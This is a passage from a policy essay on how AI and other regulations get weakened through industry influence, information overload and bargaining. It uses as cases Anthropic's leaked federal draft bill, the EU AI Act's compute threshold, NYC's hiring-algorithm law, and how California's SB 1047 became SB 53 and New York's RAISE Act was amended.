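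The draft would also have overridden the main state laws on frontier AI, including California's SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois. States would have lost authority over public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Laws on child safety and civil rights would have stayed in force.

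The strongest objections concerned what it would take to stop a dangerous model. Suppose an evaluator finds that a newly released model gives real help with building a biological weapon. Under the draft, the evaluator has 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department. Commerce cannot block the model on its own and has to petition a federal court. It must make its own detailed case that the danger is foreseeable and imminent, and that it involves more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The judge decides every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator, and must also consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Unless the developer withdraws the model, it stays available until the judge rules.

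Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The omission may matter less because Commerce's whole petition would be about that harm. But a judge may well give the harm less weight if only a party to the case raises it, while the statute requires the judge to consider the other side.

Critics compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had introduced in the House of Representatives in July. An earlier version of that bill would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and Hashim found that the two bills treated state laws on frontier AI in mostly similar ways. But the FRONTIER Act included standards for evaluators, and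 unlike Anthropic's draft, it did not stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that Anthropic's draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model than it is under existing law.

Hashim also said the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways. It had better provisions on companies' security, and it addressed models that escape their developer's control and the risks of AI systems that automate AI research.

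Anthropic at first defended the text. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Within days Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, published a longer reply, which Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) quotes at length. Cimino promised to revise the preemption language so that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model. He noted that the damage thresholds came from California law, but thought it was probably time to re-evaluate them. He defended requiring a court order to halt a model, arguing that this power is substantial and open to abuse, but accepted that the bar must not be so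 high that the power is never used.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on 7 December that some congressional offices had asked for text reflecting the company's approach, and that the team had gone beyond its task by producing a complete document with preemption language that was too broad. He had not read the document himself, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

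### Was it capture?

Carpenter and Moss's test begins with the public interest, which here requires a government that can stop a dangerous model quickly but can't stop models arbitrarily. Critics of the draft stressed the need for speed, while Anthropic had recent experience of the danger of arbitrary action. Earlier in 2026 the Commerce Department had used its export control powers to order the company to keep all foreign nationals away from its Fable 5 model. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply and disabled the most powerful version of the model. Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court over being blacklisted as a supply chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

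A company with that history might want a judge involved even if it cared only about safety. Mowshowitz takes the risk of abuse seriously, but would let the government block a model first and have the developer challenge the order in court soon afterwards. That seems better for the gravest risks, because a catastrophe during a court hearing can't be undone, while a developer that wins its case has lost some days of business. But officials could use the threat of a block to extract other concessions, and the fairness of the arrangement depends on how quickly courts hear the challenge. The lack of standards for evaluators is harder to defend as a protection against abuse, since lenient auditors don't protect a company from arbitrary orders.

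The test also requires that policy moved towards what the industry wanted. The draft was at most an attempt at capture, because it never became law and Anthropic agreed to rewrite part of it.

The company wrote the text and gave it to legislators, which suggests that it pushed deliberately. Amodei's statement that he hadn't read the text is relevant to his own intentions, but not to what the bill would have done. Congressional offices requested the text, which makes the company look less aggressive but also shows how a company can set the agenda. Offices that need legislative text on a technical subject may turn to a company that the law would regulate, and its draft then becomes the version that others amend.

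If the clauses on court orders appear in a later bill, researchers will be able to compare the wording line by line only because someone leaked the document.

OpenAI also offered Congress a plan, published eight days before Anthropic's June framework. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI had specified preemption in far more detail than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors on which the rest of the plan depended. Legislators who adopted such a plan could block state laws immediately but wait years for the federal system meant to replace them.

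### When safety becomes an argument against regulation

Yew and Judge argued in 2025 that companies can use "AI safety" claims to resist binding oversight. A company that publishes a safety framework and tests its own models can tell legislators that the work is already under way. If legislators then write a law, the company's existing practice is the obvious model, and stricter requirements look untried.

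Some of Anthropic's record fits this account. In 2024 California's legislature was considering SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53. In its letter on the bill, Anthropic asked for "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement", according to a passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*. The state would have punished companies for causing catastrophes instead of deciding beforehand how they should prevent them. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 the following year, it wrote that the requirements "would formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed. The former staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed had said, speaking generally, that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that it avoids new costs while its competitors have to catch up.

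Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern about AI may be genuine, and agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But Amodei's company is winning that competition, and Karpf sees no reason to let the industry police itself. Even a sincere executive has to satisfy investors, and may be mistaken about which rules the public needs.

Those who see the support as sincere can point to the same endorsement of SB 53, in which Anthropic praised the bill for exempting start-ups and smaller companies. A company trying to burden small rivals would be unlikely to praise that exemption. Turning a voluntary practice into a legal duty is also valuable, because a company can abandon its own policy when money is short but must still follow the law. One of Wei's interviewees, a technology policy analyst, believed that some companies could fully support putting public health and safety first.

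Amodei describes Anthropic's approach as pragmatic, saying it sought the strictest rules that could pass and was attacked by both opponents of regulation and safety advocates. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, he wrote that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. A week later he promised that Anthropic would support compulsory testing and audits, giving evaluators the kind of access employees have, and a waiting period to slow the use of AI to build better AI. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), which carries his post in Chinese, reports that he also wants rules under which serious safety risks could delay or stop a release, and federal law that serves mainly as a minimum for the states.

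These commitments go well beyond the October draft. Outsiders can check them against the bills Anthropic supports and, if they become public, the amendments it requests. In October the company's private text was weaker than its published framework. The evidence fits several explanations, and a legislator can reject a weak clause without deciding which is right. Amodei says the team made mistakes. Cimino's reply suggests the company was being politically realistic, since some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any bill that leaves state regulation untouched. Mowshowitz thinks the company put its business interests first.

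## Officials who only partly understand what they regulate

A rule can weaken even when no official favours the industry, because officials usually have to write it before they fully understand what they are regulating. They may regulate something they can count instead of the danger itself, or take their definitions from the firms that know the product. When a firm says a clause is unworkable, they may not know whether the firm is right. Once the rule is in force, they may be unable to tell who is breaking it.

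### Regulating what officials can count

The EU AI Act puts extra duties, such as adversarial testing, on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Nobody can measure systemic risk directly. The Act presumes that a model poses it if training used more than 10^25 computing operations. A common rule of thumb estimates this number as six times the model's parameters (the values that training adjusts) times the tokens, or pieces of text, in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. Training it on two trillion more tokens would raise the total to 1.02 × 10^25, above the threshold, but would hardly make the model more dangerous.

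This stand-in has advantages. A developer can calculate the figure before training starts, and two people with the same records will get the same answer. Larger training runs have also generally produced more capable models. But a small model trained on data about viruses might help someone build a weapon while staying far below the threshold. The Act allows for such errors by letting the Commission designate models below the threshold and letting providers argue that a model above it does not pose systemic risk. Both provisions need officials who can judge a model on its merits, a skill they don't need to apply a simple threshold.

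Officials have trouble checking how much computation developers use to train a model. In *Position*, Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) compared AI policies in the EU, the United States and China with the techniques available to implement them. They found no method for verifying whether someone was training a large model, so governments depended on developers to report it. Some researchers had proposed chips that limit or report the number of computations they perform. The AI Act and Biden's executive order also called for evaluations of dangerous abilities, but for many risks none existed yet. If a legislature requires a test that nobody has invented, someone has to decide later what the test will be, and developers have the most experience with their own models.

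Trump's Executive Order 14409 uses a classified benchmark of how good a model is at hacking. This measures the danger more directly than a compute threshold, which is crude but open to outside criticism. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the benchmark's threshold and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The paper proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which do not depend on money from AI developers. The agency presumably knows a great deal about hacking, so ignorance is less of a concern here than errors that nobody else can see.

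### Too much information

Officials can also lose control of a rule because they receive more information than they can handle. The law professor Wendy Wagner used the term "information capture" in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010) to mean gaining control over regulatory decisions through excessive information and the burden of dealing with it. The term can also cover withholding information, as the electricity company's regulator did in Laffont and Tirole's model.

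US agencies generally make rules by publishing a proposal, inviting comments from anyone, and then issuing a final version. They must consider all the comments, and a court can strike down a rule if the agency answers a serious objection poorly. Commenters don't have to be brief or separate important points from trivial ones, a problem Wagner calls "filter failure".

Suppose a chemical company sends an agency forty technical objections with supporting reports, and the staff have to answer each one. A small health charity can't afford the engineers it would need to read the reports and find out which objections matter, so it drops out. The agency has lost the people most likely to tell it which objections were weak. Each concession it makes will look like a sensible reply to a detailed point, even if the concessions together remove much of the rule.

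Wagner argues that this can happen even to officials determined to resist it, and even when the company is not trying to manipulate anyone. A cautious lawyer may include every argument because leaving one out could forfeit the right to raise it in court. Carpenter and Moss would not call that capture, because it is not deliberate.

### Ninety rules on toxic air pollution

In *Rulemaking in the Shade*, Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011) looked for this pattern in 90 rules that the US Environmental Protection Agency issued between 1994 and 2009. Each rule limited toxic emissions from one industry, such as boat manufacturing or coke ovens. The agency had a reputation for resisting bribes and cosy relationships, so any tilt towards industry was more likely to come from the process than from weak-willed staff. Law students used the agency's records to count its contacts with outside groups.

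| | Industry | Public-interest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Informal contacts before the proposal, average per rule | 84 | 0.7 |
| Formal comments on the proposal, average per rule | 35 | 2.4 |
| Share of all formal comments | 81% | 4% |
| Share of rules on which they commented | 100% | 48% |

Before the agency published a proposal, it had about 120 informal contacts with industry for every one with a public-interest group. It averaged nine per rule with state regulators. Its formal requests for information led to another 86 written exchanges with industry per rule. The agency needed these exchanges because the law required it to base each limit on what the cleanest plants could achieve, and the companies held much of the data. One official said that without industry's help the agency would write ridiculous rules, "because we don't fully understand what the hell we are regulating".

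Early contact is valuable because an agency that changes a proposal too much has to publish it again and take a second round of comments. One company official described leading a nine-month effort to write a 300-page draft regulation, including technical data. The team based it on the company's design and operating practices and gave it to the agency before the agency had really started. The official thought it had "a tremendous impact". An agency that starts from such a draft adopts the company's view of good practice, and its staff may not know enough to see what a different company would have written.

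Once a proposal was public, commenters raised an average of 22 significant issues per rule, and the agency made about 13 changes in response. Of these changes, 83 per cent weakened the rule in some way. Rules with more industry comments had more weakening changes (a correlation of 0.56). The agency turned down about a third of the requests to weaken a rule but more than half of the requests to strengthen one.

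The figures on contacts are much more reliable than those on changes. The students' agreement about which changes favoured public-interest groups scored only 0.36, where 1 means full agreement. The agency's summaries usually did not name the commenter, so the researchers assumed that industry had asked for every weakening change. They also could not separate small adjustments from large exemptions. Some of the changes may have been improvements, because an agency that doesn't fully understand coke ovens will probably set a few requirements that no coke oven can meet.

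Wagner and colleagues found it unlikely that the agency had proposed stricter rules than it wanted so that it could give ground later, because courts examine each objection separately and give no credit for a fair compromise overall. Court rulings are the most direct evidence that some rules ended up too weak. Six of the 90 rules went to a final judgment, and environmental groups won challenges to five of them. In some of these cases, the agency had refused to limit a pollutant because most plants had not yet found a way to control it. But environmental groups choose which rules to challenge, so these rulings don't show that the other 84 rules were too lenient.

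Environmental groups had a large influence on when the agency issued its rules. It issued 73 per cent of them under court-ordered deadlines, which Wagner and colleagues attribute mostly or entirely to the groups' lawsuits. Such suits are cheap and nearly always succeed, and the pollutants had been almost unregulated before. But a hurried agency depends even more on companies for information, so the deadlines may have made the rules weaker as well as earlier.

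The agency revised 70 per cent of the rules at least once after publication, usually without inviting comments. A public-interest group that had spent its budget on the proposal would have needed to keep watching the rules for years.

### Who brings the evidence on AI?

AI companies might overwhelm regulators with technical evidence in the same way. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. They collected comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI issued by ten US federal agencies. After removing very short comments and mass mailings, they used a language model to extract every source cited in the remaining 2,664 comments.

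Businesses' comments contained fewer citations than those of any other group except private individuals. Comments of the same length from trade associations, governments, civil society groups and universities contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which relied mainly on websites. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. They also note that this record fits badly with the industry's calls for "evidence-based policymaking".

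The study is good evidence against the claim that companies dominate public comments by citing the most research. It is much weaker evidence against Wagner's theory, which is about the total amount of material and the effort of reading it, because comparing at equal length removes differences in amount. The researchers also excluded supplementary attachments to focus on sources that commenters cited directly, so a company could attach a 300-page technical report without affecting the results.

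Citations are also an imperfect measure of technical information. An engineer who describes a company's unpublished tests may cite nothing, yet this is the kind of knowledge the air-pollution officials most wanted. The "business" category also excludes trade associations, which cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual firms, so the figure for businesses understates how much formal evidence industry as a whole supplied. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies and their associations divide the work, with the associations making the legal case.

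The biggest limitation is that Tran and colleagues studied the public comment stage. In the air-pollution study, the imbalance was greatest before there was a proposal to comment on, and public comments on AI do not record private meetings. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the industry has a large advantage in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony. They could not test whether the citations influenced anyone, partly because many of the proposals and requests had not yet led to a regulation.

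Tran and colleagues found that just 38 organisations made 55 per cent of all self-citations in the comments. Thirteen were civil society groups, ten were businesses, nine were universities and six were trade associations. Tran and colleagues think these organisations pose a greater risk of information capture through comments than industry as a whole does. Citing one's own research can narrow what officials see, but a specialist in a small field may have little else to cite.

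Even a detailed response from an agency doesn't prove that a comment influenced the rule. Tran and colleagues report a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In roughly two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, the binding text did not change. Agencies often cited comments they went on to reject, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments to build a record that will stand up in court, while keeping control of the policy.

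Love's finding is a reason not to treat every reply to a company as a concession. But the other third may include the changes that mattered most to the companies. An agency that had already accepted an industry's view while drafting would also have little left to change, so it would look independent by this measure. Earlier research is mixed. Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues found that businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules, while some computer-based studies of large numbers of comments found only weak links between what commenters requested and what they got.

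### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144 shows what can happen when officials cannot tell whom their rule covers. Many employers use software to score or rank job applicants, and the software may favour one race or gender. Under the law, passed in 2021, an employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must have the tool independently audited every year for racial and gender bias, publish the results and notify applicants. In theory, applicants could then avoid employers with biased tools, and employers would have a reason to choose fairer tools.

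Local Law 144 does not forbid employers from using a biased tool. If a tool approves 50 per cent of men and 35 per cent of women, the ratio is 0.7, and US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a rough sign of possible discrimination. The employer can publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, though other discrimination laws still apply. The research group Data & Society, in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, described a right for applicants to request an alternative method, but employers do not have to provide one unless another law requires it.

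The law's scope shrank before it took effect. The original proposal aimed to cover most automated hiring tools, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*, while the final version covered only those that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection then had to define that phrase. Its 2023 rules limited it to three situations:

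1. The employer relies only on the software's score, ranking or similar output.
2. The employer considers several factors but gives the software's output more weight than any other.
3. The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including by a person.

Employers can easily avoid this definition, even by accident. An employer might give the software's score a weight of 30 per cent, and give 35 per cent each to a recruiter's rating and an interview. If the software's scores range from 0 to 100 but nearly all the human ratings fall between 70 and 75, the software can move an applicant's total by 30 points, while the recruiter and the interview together can move it by only 3.5. In practice the software's score determines who gets the job, but because it doesn't carry the largest formal weight, the employer could reasonably conclude that the law does not apply.

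The rules went through two rounds of public comment. CIO Dive reports that comments at the second hearing led to changes in the final version, but this does not show whose comments they were or that employers obtained the narrow definition. The department may also have wanted a test that sounded precise. Either way, the test depends on how an employer makes decisions internally, which the department does not know.

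*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 students acting as job seekers checked the websites of 391 employers in early 2024 and found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. SHRM, an association for human-resources professionals, quotes the journalism professor Hilke Schellmann as calling the law "absolutely toothless".

The numbers are weaker evidence of noncompliance than they look, because nobody outside the companies knows how many had to publish anything. An employer with no published audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or might never have heard of the law. It might also have run an audit, disliked the result and kept it private. Investigators can therefore count the employers who comply but can't identify those who don't, a situation known as "null compliance". Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, which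 could mean that the tools were fair or that employers with worse results didn't publish them.

Employers would have had good reason to withhold poor results. Publishing one gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue for discrimination, and a lawsuit can cost much more than the fines, which run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 in a year.

Later counts were also low. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) searched for every public audit up to early November 2024 and found 44 reports, covering about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies. The law did have some effect that such counts don't measure. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) describes employers that moved away from the tools even without enforcement. Whether that helped applicants depends on how fair the human recruiters were, which no law requires employers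 to audit.

The department relied on complaints to find violations, but applicants can't complain about software they don't know exists. It received two complaints in two years, according to the IT company blog post *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, which summarises an audit by the New York State Comptroller. The department also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations.

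DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and the department's compliance reviews inaccurate. In an announcement reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the comptroller said that the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

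Better-trained staff could fix only some of this. The state's auditors found violations that the department had missed, so more careful reviews would help. But they would not reveal a tool that an employer has not disclosed. To find undisclosed tools, the department would need either the power to inspect employers on its own initiative, which the law did not give it, or a register in which every employer had to declare its hiring software, including software the employer considers exempt.

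### Would more expertise make rules stronger?

Reuel and colleagues want governments to hire more technical specialists to write and enforce AI rules. The three best-known government teams that test frontier models differ in what they can demand from developers. The EU's AI Office, which had 36 evaluation staff in summer 2026, has legal powers over developers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute both began by testing models under voluntary agreements. A team that relies on such agreements may have excellent researchers but still see only what a developer chooses to show it.

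More expertise may not lead to stricter rules, as the former congressional staffer in Wei and colleagues' study suggested. This could happen without any industry influence. Suppose companies raise 25 objections to a draft rule, of which 20 are sound and 5 are self-serving. Officials who can't tell the difference accept 60 per cent of each kind, which is 12 sound objections and 3 self-serving ones. Specialists accept 18 sound objections and 1 self-serving one, so they make more concessions (19 rather than 15) but write a better rule.

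If only 10 of the 25 objections are sound, the untrained officials still accept 15, while the specialists accept 12, of which 9 are sound and 3 are self-serving. So the effect of expertise on a rule's strictness depends on how many of the industry's objections are justified. In both cases the specialists accept only a third as many self-serving objections as the untrained officials do. Someone who judged them by the number of strict clauses that survived would wrongly conclude that the specialists did worse in the first case.

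The air-pollution rules also suggest that expertise alone is not enough. The agency commissioned an average of more than twenty contractor studies per rule, yet still needed the companies to tell it how their plants worked. AI specialists would face the same difficulty if the most important facts were in a developer's unpublished test results. They would know better which results to ask for, but would still need the power to obtain them.

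The case for expertise is stronger in enforcement than in drafting, because a specialist who checks compliance mostly finds violations that others have missed, while one who helps write a rule may find good reasons to loosen it. The New York auditors didn't need advanced knowledge of machine learning to improve on the city's result. For a frontier model, however, an inspector may have to judge whether a developer's test could detect a dangerous ability, and someone without technical training could easily accept a worthless test with a reassuring score.

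## Competing interests at many decision points

A policy can weaken even when officials understand it and no company lobbies against it, because it usually needs the agreement of many people with other priorities. Each step where a person or body must agree before the policy can proceed is a decision point. A bill may face a dozen of them before it becomes law, and more before it has any effect.

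### Seventy agreements in Oakland

The best-known study of this problem concerns a jobs programme in Oakland, California. In 1966 the US Economic Development Administration promised about $23 million for public works that would create permanent jobs for minorities. Much of the plan depended on an aircraft hangar and a terminal, where a private company would expand and hire local workers. Three years later the agency had spent only about $3 million.

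*Implementation* (Pressman and Wildavsky, 1984; first published in 1973) found no villain behind the problems of the Economic Development Administration's program in Oakland. *The EDA in Oakland* (O'Toole, 2011) recounts that the money was available, local leaders liked the plan and there was little conflict. The causes that Pressman and Wildavsky found "were of a prosaic and everyday character". People had to approve designs, budgets and hiring plans, and then keep to what they had approved. Some had more urgent projects, and some followed procedures that did not fit with anyone else's.

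Pressman and Wildavsky counted 30 decision points, which together required 70 separate agreements. If each agreement has the same probability p, and each is independent of the others, the probability that all n of them come through is:

P = p^n

If each agreement is 95 per cent likely (p = 0.95), the chance of reaching fourteen agreements is below one half (0.95^14 ≈ 0.49). With seventy agreements, each must be 99 per cent likely for the chance of success to be about the same (0.99^70 ≈ 0.49).

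| Chance of each agreement | 14 agreements | 70 agreements |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 23% | 0.06% |
| 95% | 49% | 3% |
| 99% | 87% | 49% |

So a programme can fail even though every participant is very likely to say yes. The book's subtitle includes the phrase "Why It's Amazing that Federal Programs Work at All".

### Why many programmes work anyway

Many federal programmes do work, so something in the calculation must be wrong. Elinor Bowen replied in 1982 that agreements are not independent and that people who want a policy to succeed can improve its odds.

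A policy's supporters can ask again when a party refuses. If each party is as likely to accept a second request as the first, its overall chance of agreeing rises from 95 to 99.75 per cent, and the chance of getting all seventy agreements rises from 3 to 84 per cent. That estimate is too high, because a party that has refused once probably had a reason. If only half of those who refuse change their minds, the chance is 17 per cent. Asking again also takes time, so persistence may save a policy but delay its start.

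Officials can also bundle agreements. If they combine the seventy agreements into fourteen packages, and each package is as likely to go through as a single agreement was, the chance of overall success rises from 3 to 49 per cent. Bundling works best when each package contains something for everyone who must approve it, but one item that they strongly oppose can cause the other four to be rejected too.

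One party's agreement can also make others more likely to agree. If the first ten parties each have a 95 per cent chance of agreeing, and their agreement raises the chance for each of the other sixty to 99.9 per cent, the chance that all seventy agree is about 56 per cent. It therefore matters whom a sponsor approaches first.

Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, criticised the original model more strongly. He found no empirical basis for the probabilities and concluded that the model fits only one special case of how policies reach practice. He also suggested that success may require organisations to depend on one another, which the formula counts as a source of risk. These criticisms are right about the numbers, since nobody has measured the chance that a budget office approves a hangar, and 0.95 is a guess. But the model still shows that small, reasonable hesitations multiply,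 and that anyone who looks at them one at a time will underestimate their combined effect.

### Paying for agreement

Bowen's list of tactics also included "policy reduction", which means asking for less. This tactic is the most important one for regulation because a bill has many clauses, and its sponsor can drop one and still have a bill. The parties in Oakland had little to trade because an airline can't use half a hangar.

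Suppose a bill faces fourteen votes, each with a 95 per cent chance of success. If its sponsor refuses to change a word, it has a 49 per cent chance of passing at full strength. Suppose instead that the sponsor makes a concession before each vote, which raises the chance of winning that vote to 99 per cent but removes 5 per cent of the bill's remaining strength. The bill's chance of passing rises to 87 per cent, but it would pass with only 49 per cent of its original strength.

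Whether conceding is worthwhile depends on how much each concession weakens the law. Multiplying the chance of passing by the strength that remains gives 0.42 for the sponsor who concedes and 0.49 for the one who refuses. If each concession weakened the law by 3 per cent, conceding would give 0.57. The two strategies give equal results at about 4 per cent. The calculation assumes that a law at half strength is worth half as much as one at full strength, which is often false.

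All fourteen parties in this example like the bill. Each asks for a small change and may think the bill is still as good as before. The sponsor doesn't know the probabilities, so someone who would have voted yes anyway can win a concession by sounding doubtful. Bills whose sponsors refused to bargain and lost are mostly forgotten, so the laws on the books look more uniformly diluted than the proposals legislators considered.

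A sponsor can also win support in other ways. *Preferred Policies When There is a Concern for Probability of Adoption* (Zeckhauser, 1981) examines ten pieces of environmental legislation and describes how legislators spread gains and losses by coupling a measure with other legislation, phasing it in, or using uncertainty about who would bear the cost. Zeckhauser treats this as part of choosing a policy well, since an ideal policy with no chance of adoption helps nobody. A later start date is a common concession because it gives opponents relief without changing the text that supporters want.

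### Agreeing on words instead of content

Parties can also agree on a vague phrase that each interprets differently. *Using a Stages Model to Reveal the Politics*, a commentary on health policy, describes policymakers who adopt ambiguous policies to appeal to conflicting groups, or who leave out effective measures that arouse opposition, such as sex education for schoolchildren.

The vague phrase does not settle the conflict. It leaves it for whoever has to carry out the policy. In 1995 Matland sorted policies by how clear they are and by how much the organisations involved disagree, which gives four kinds of implementation:

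| | Little conflict | Much conflict |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear policy** | Administrative: the outcome depends on resources | Political: it depends on who has the power to insist |
| **Vague policy** | Experimental: it depends on local conditions and on who takes part | Symbolic: it depends on which coalition is stronger in each place |

New York City's law on hiring algorithms became more "symbolic" when the council let the city's consumer department define the law's key phrase. A council member who had wanted broad coverage had no vote on that definition.

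Winter (1986), in *How Policy-Making Affects Implementation*, likewise expected failures to be more likely when a policy's goals are vague or absent. Vagueness causes problems when it hides a disagreement about the aim, but it can help when people agree on the aim and nobody yet knows how to reach it, because different offices can then try different methods. For example, a rule on testing AI models for a danger that no existing test can detect might work better if it leaves the method open.

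### California, from SB 1047 to SB 53

California's law on frontier models is the best American example of a bill bargained down over time, because the same senator, Scott Wiener, wrote both the version that failed and the version that passed. The legislature approved the first, SB 1047, in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Newsom signed the second, SB 53, in September 2025.

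| | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Developers must take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, and may not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of it | No such duty; large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut down a model and all copies they control | No requirement |
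| Whistleblowers | Protects all of a developer's employees, and contractors and advisers who work on risk | Protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents |
| Top penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training, 30% for a repeat | $1 million per violation |

Wiener had made large concessions before the veto. In August 2024 legislators removed a proposed state agency for frontier models, dropped criminal penalties for false statements to the state, and limited the Attorney General's power to sue before any harm occurred. Anthropic had asked for several of these changes in its letter on the bill. The company then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Meta and several members of Congress remained opposed, and Newsom vetoed the bill at the last decision point despite the concessions made earlier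 to other parties.

Opponents attacked the liability clauses hardest. They said a developer cannot foresee everything that customers will do with a model, and that fear of lawsuits would discourage companies from publishing models for anyone to download. Newsom's veto instead objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. But he later signed SB 53, which also relies on thresholds for computing power and revenue, so his objection can't have ruled out every law of this type. Perhaps he was willing to accept a crude threshold once the duties attached to it were lighter.

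After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. Their report, published in June 2025, favoured transparency, and Wiener based SB 53 on it. He left the liability clauses out of the new bill from the start because he knew the governor would refuse them. A researcher who compared only the successive drafts of SB 53 would therefore miss the largest change.

Legislators took yearly audits out of SB 53 in the bill's last weeks, although the academics' report had spoken well of independent assessment. The Assembly committee's list of changes does not identify who asked for each one. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. One documented request came from OpenAI, which wrote to Newsom in August 2025 to ask that California treat developers who follow comparable federal or European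 rules as complying with its own. The final law contains a limited version of this, which allows the state to accept an equivalent federal system for reporting incidents.

Developers of open models objected to the **shutdown** clause because they cannot switch off a copy that someone else has downloaded. Wiener resolved this objection in 2024 by limiting the duty to copies under the developer's control, so it does not explain why SB 53 omits the clause. Most likely, a bill about transparency had no obvious place for it. SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control that kills or injures someone, but it does not require them to be able to shut the model down.

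Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments also narrowed whistleblower protections. The new protections do not cover an engineer who works on a model's speed and happens to see a worrying test result. California's general employment law still protects that engineer for reporting a violation of the law, but it gives less protection for reporting a danger that breaks no rule, which may be the more important case with frontier models.

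SB 53 has lower maximum **penalties** than SB 1047, but they can apply before any harm occurs. For a model whose training used $1 billion of computing power, the maximum under SB 1047 would have been $100 million for a first violation, a hundred times the maximum under SB 53. SB 1047's percentage-based penalties applied only when a violation had caused harm or created an imminent threat. Under SB 53, a developer can owe up to $1 million for failing to publish a document or breaking its own framework.

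Supporters of SB 53 can point to the duties it imposes on developers, since SB 1047 was vetoed and imposed none. Large developers must now publish their safety frameworks, report critical incidents to the state within 15 days (24 hours if lives are in immediate danger), and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Newsom presented the law as a balance between public safety and a growing industry. The drawback is that each developer writes its own framework, so it can comply by following one that accepts a high level of risk.

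### New York and the price of a signature

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Its sponsors, Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, had given up outside audits and a section on whistleblowers to get it passed. Governor Kathy Hochul then had until the end of the year to act on it.

New York governors can bargain at this stage in a way that Newsom could not. The governor can offer to sign a bill if legislative leaders promise to pass specified amendments in the next session. Both chambers have already voted, but the threat of a veto lets the governor reopen any clause. Hochul proposed replacing most of the text with language from SB 53. She and the sponsors reached an agreement in December 2025, and the legislature adopted the amendments in 2026.

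| | As passed in June 2025 | As finally amended |
|---|---|---|
| Release of dangerous models | Banned if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
| Main duties apply to | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Harm covered | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
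| Reporting of incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Top penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for a repeat | $1 million, then $3 million for a repeat |
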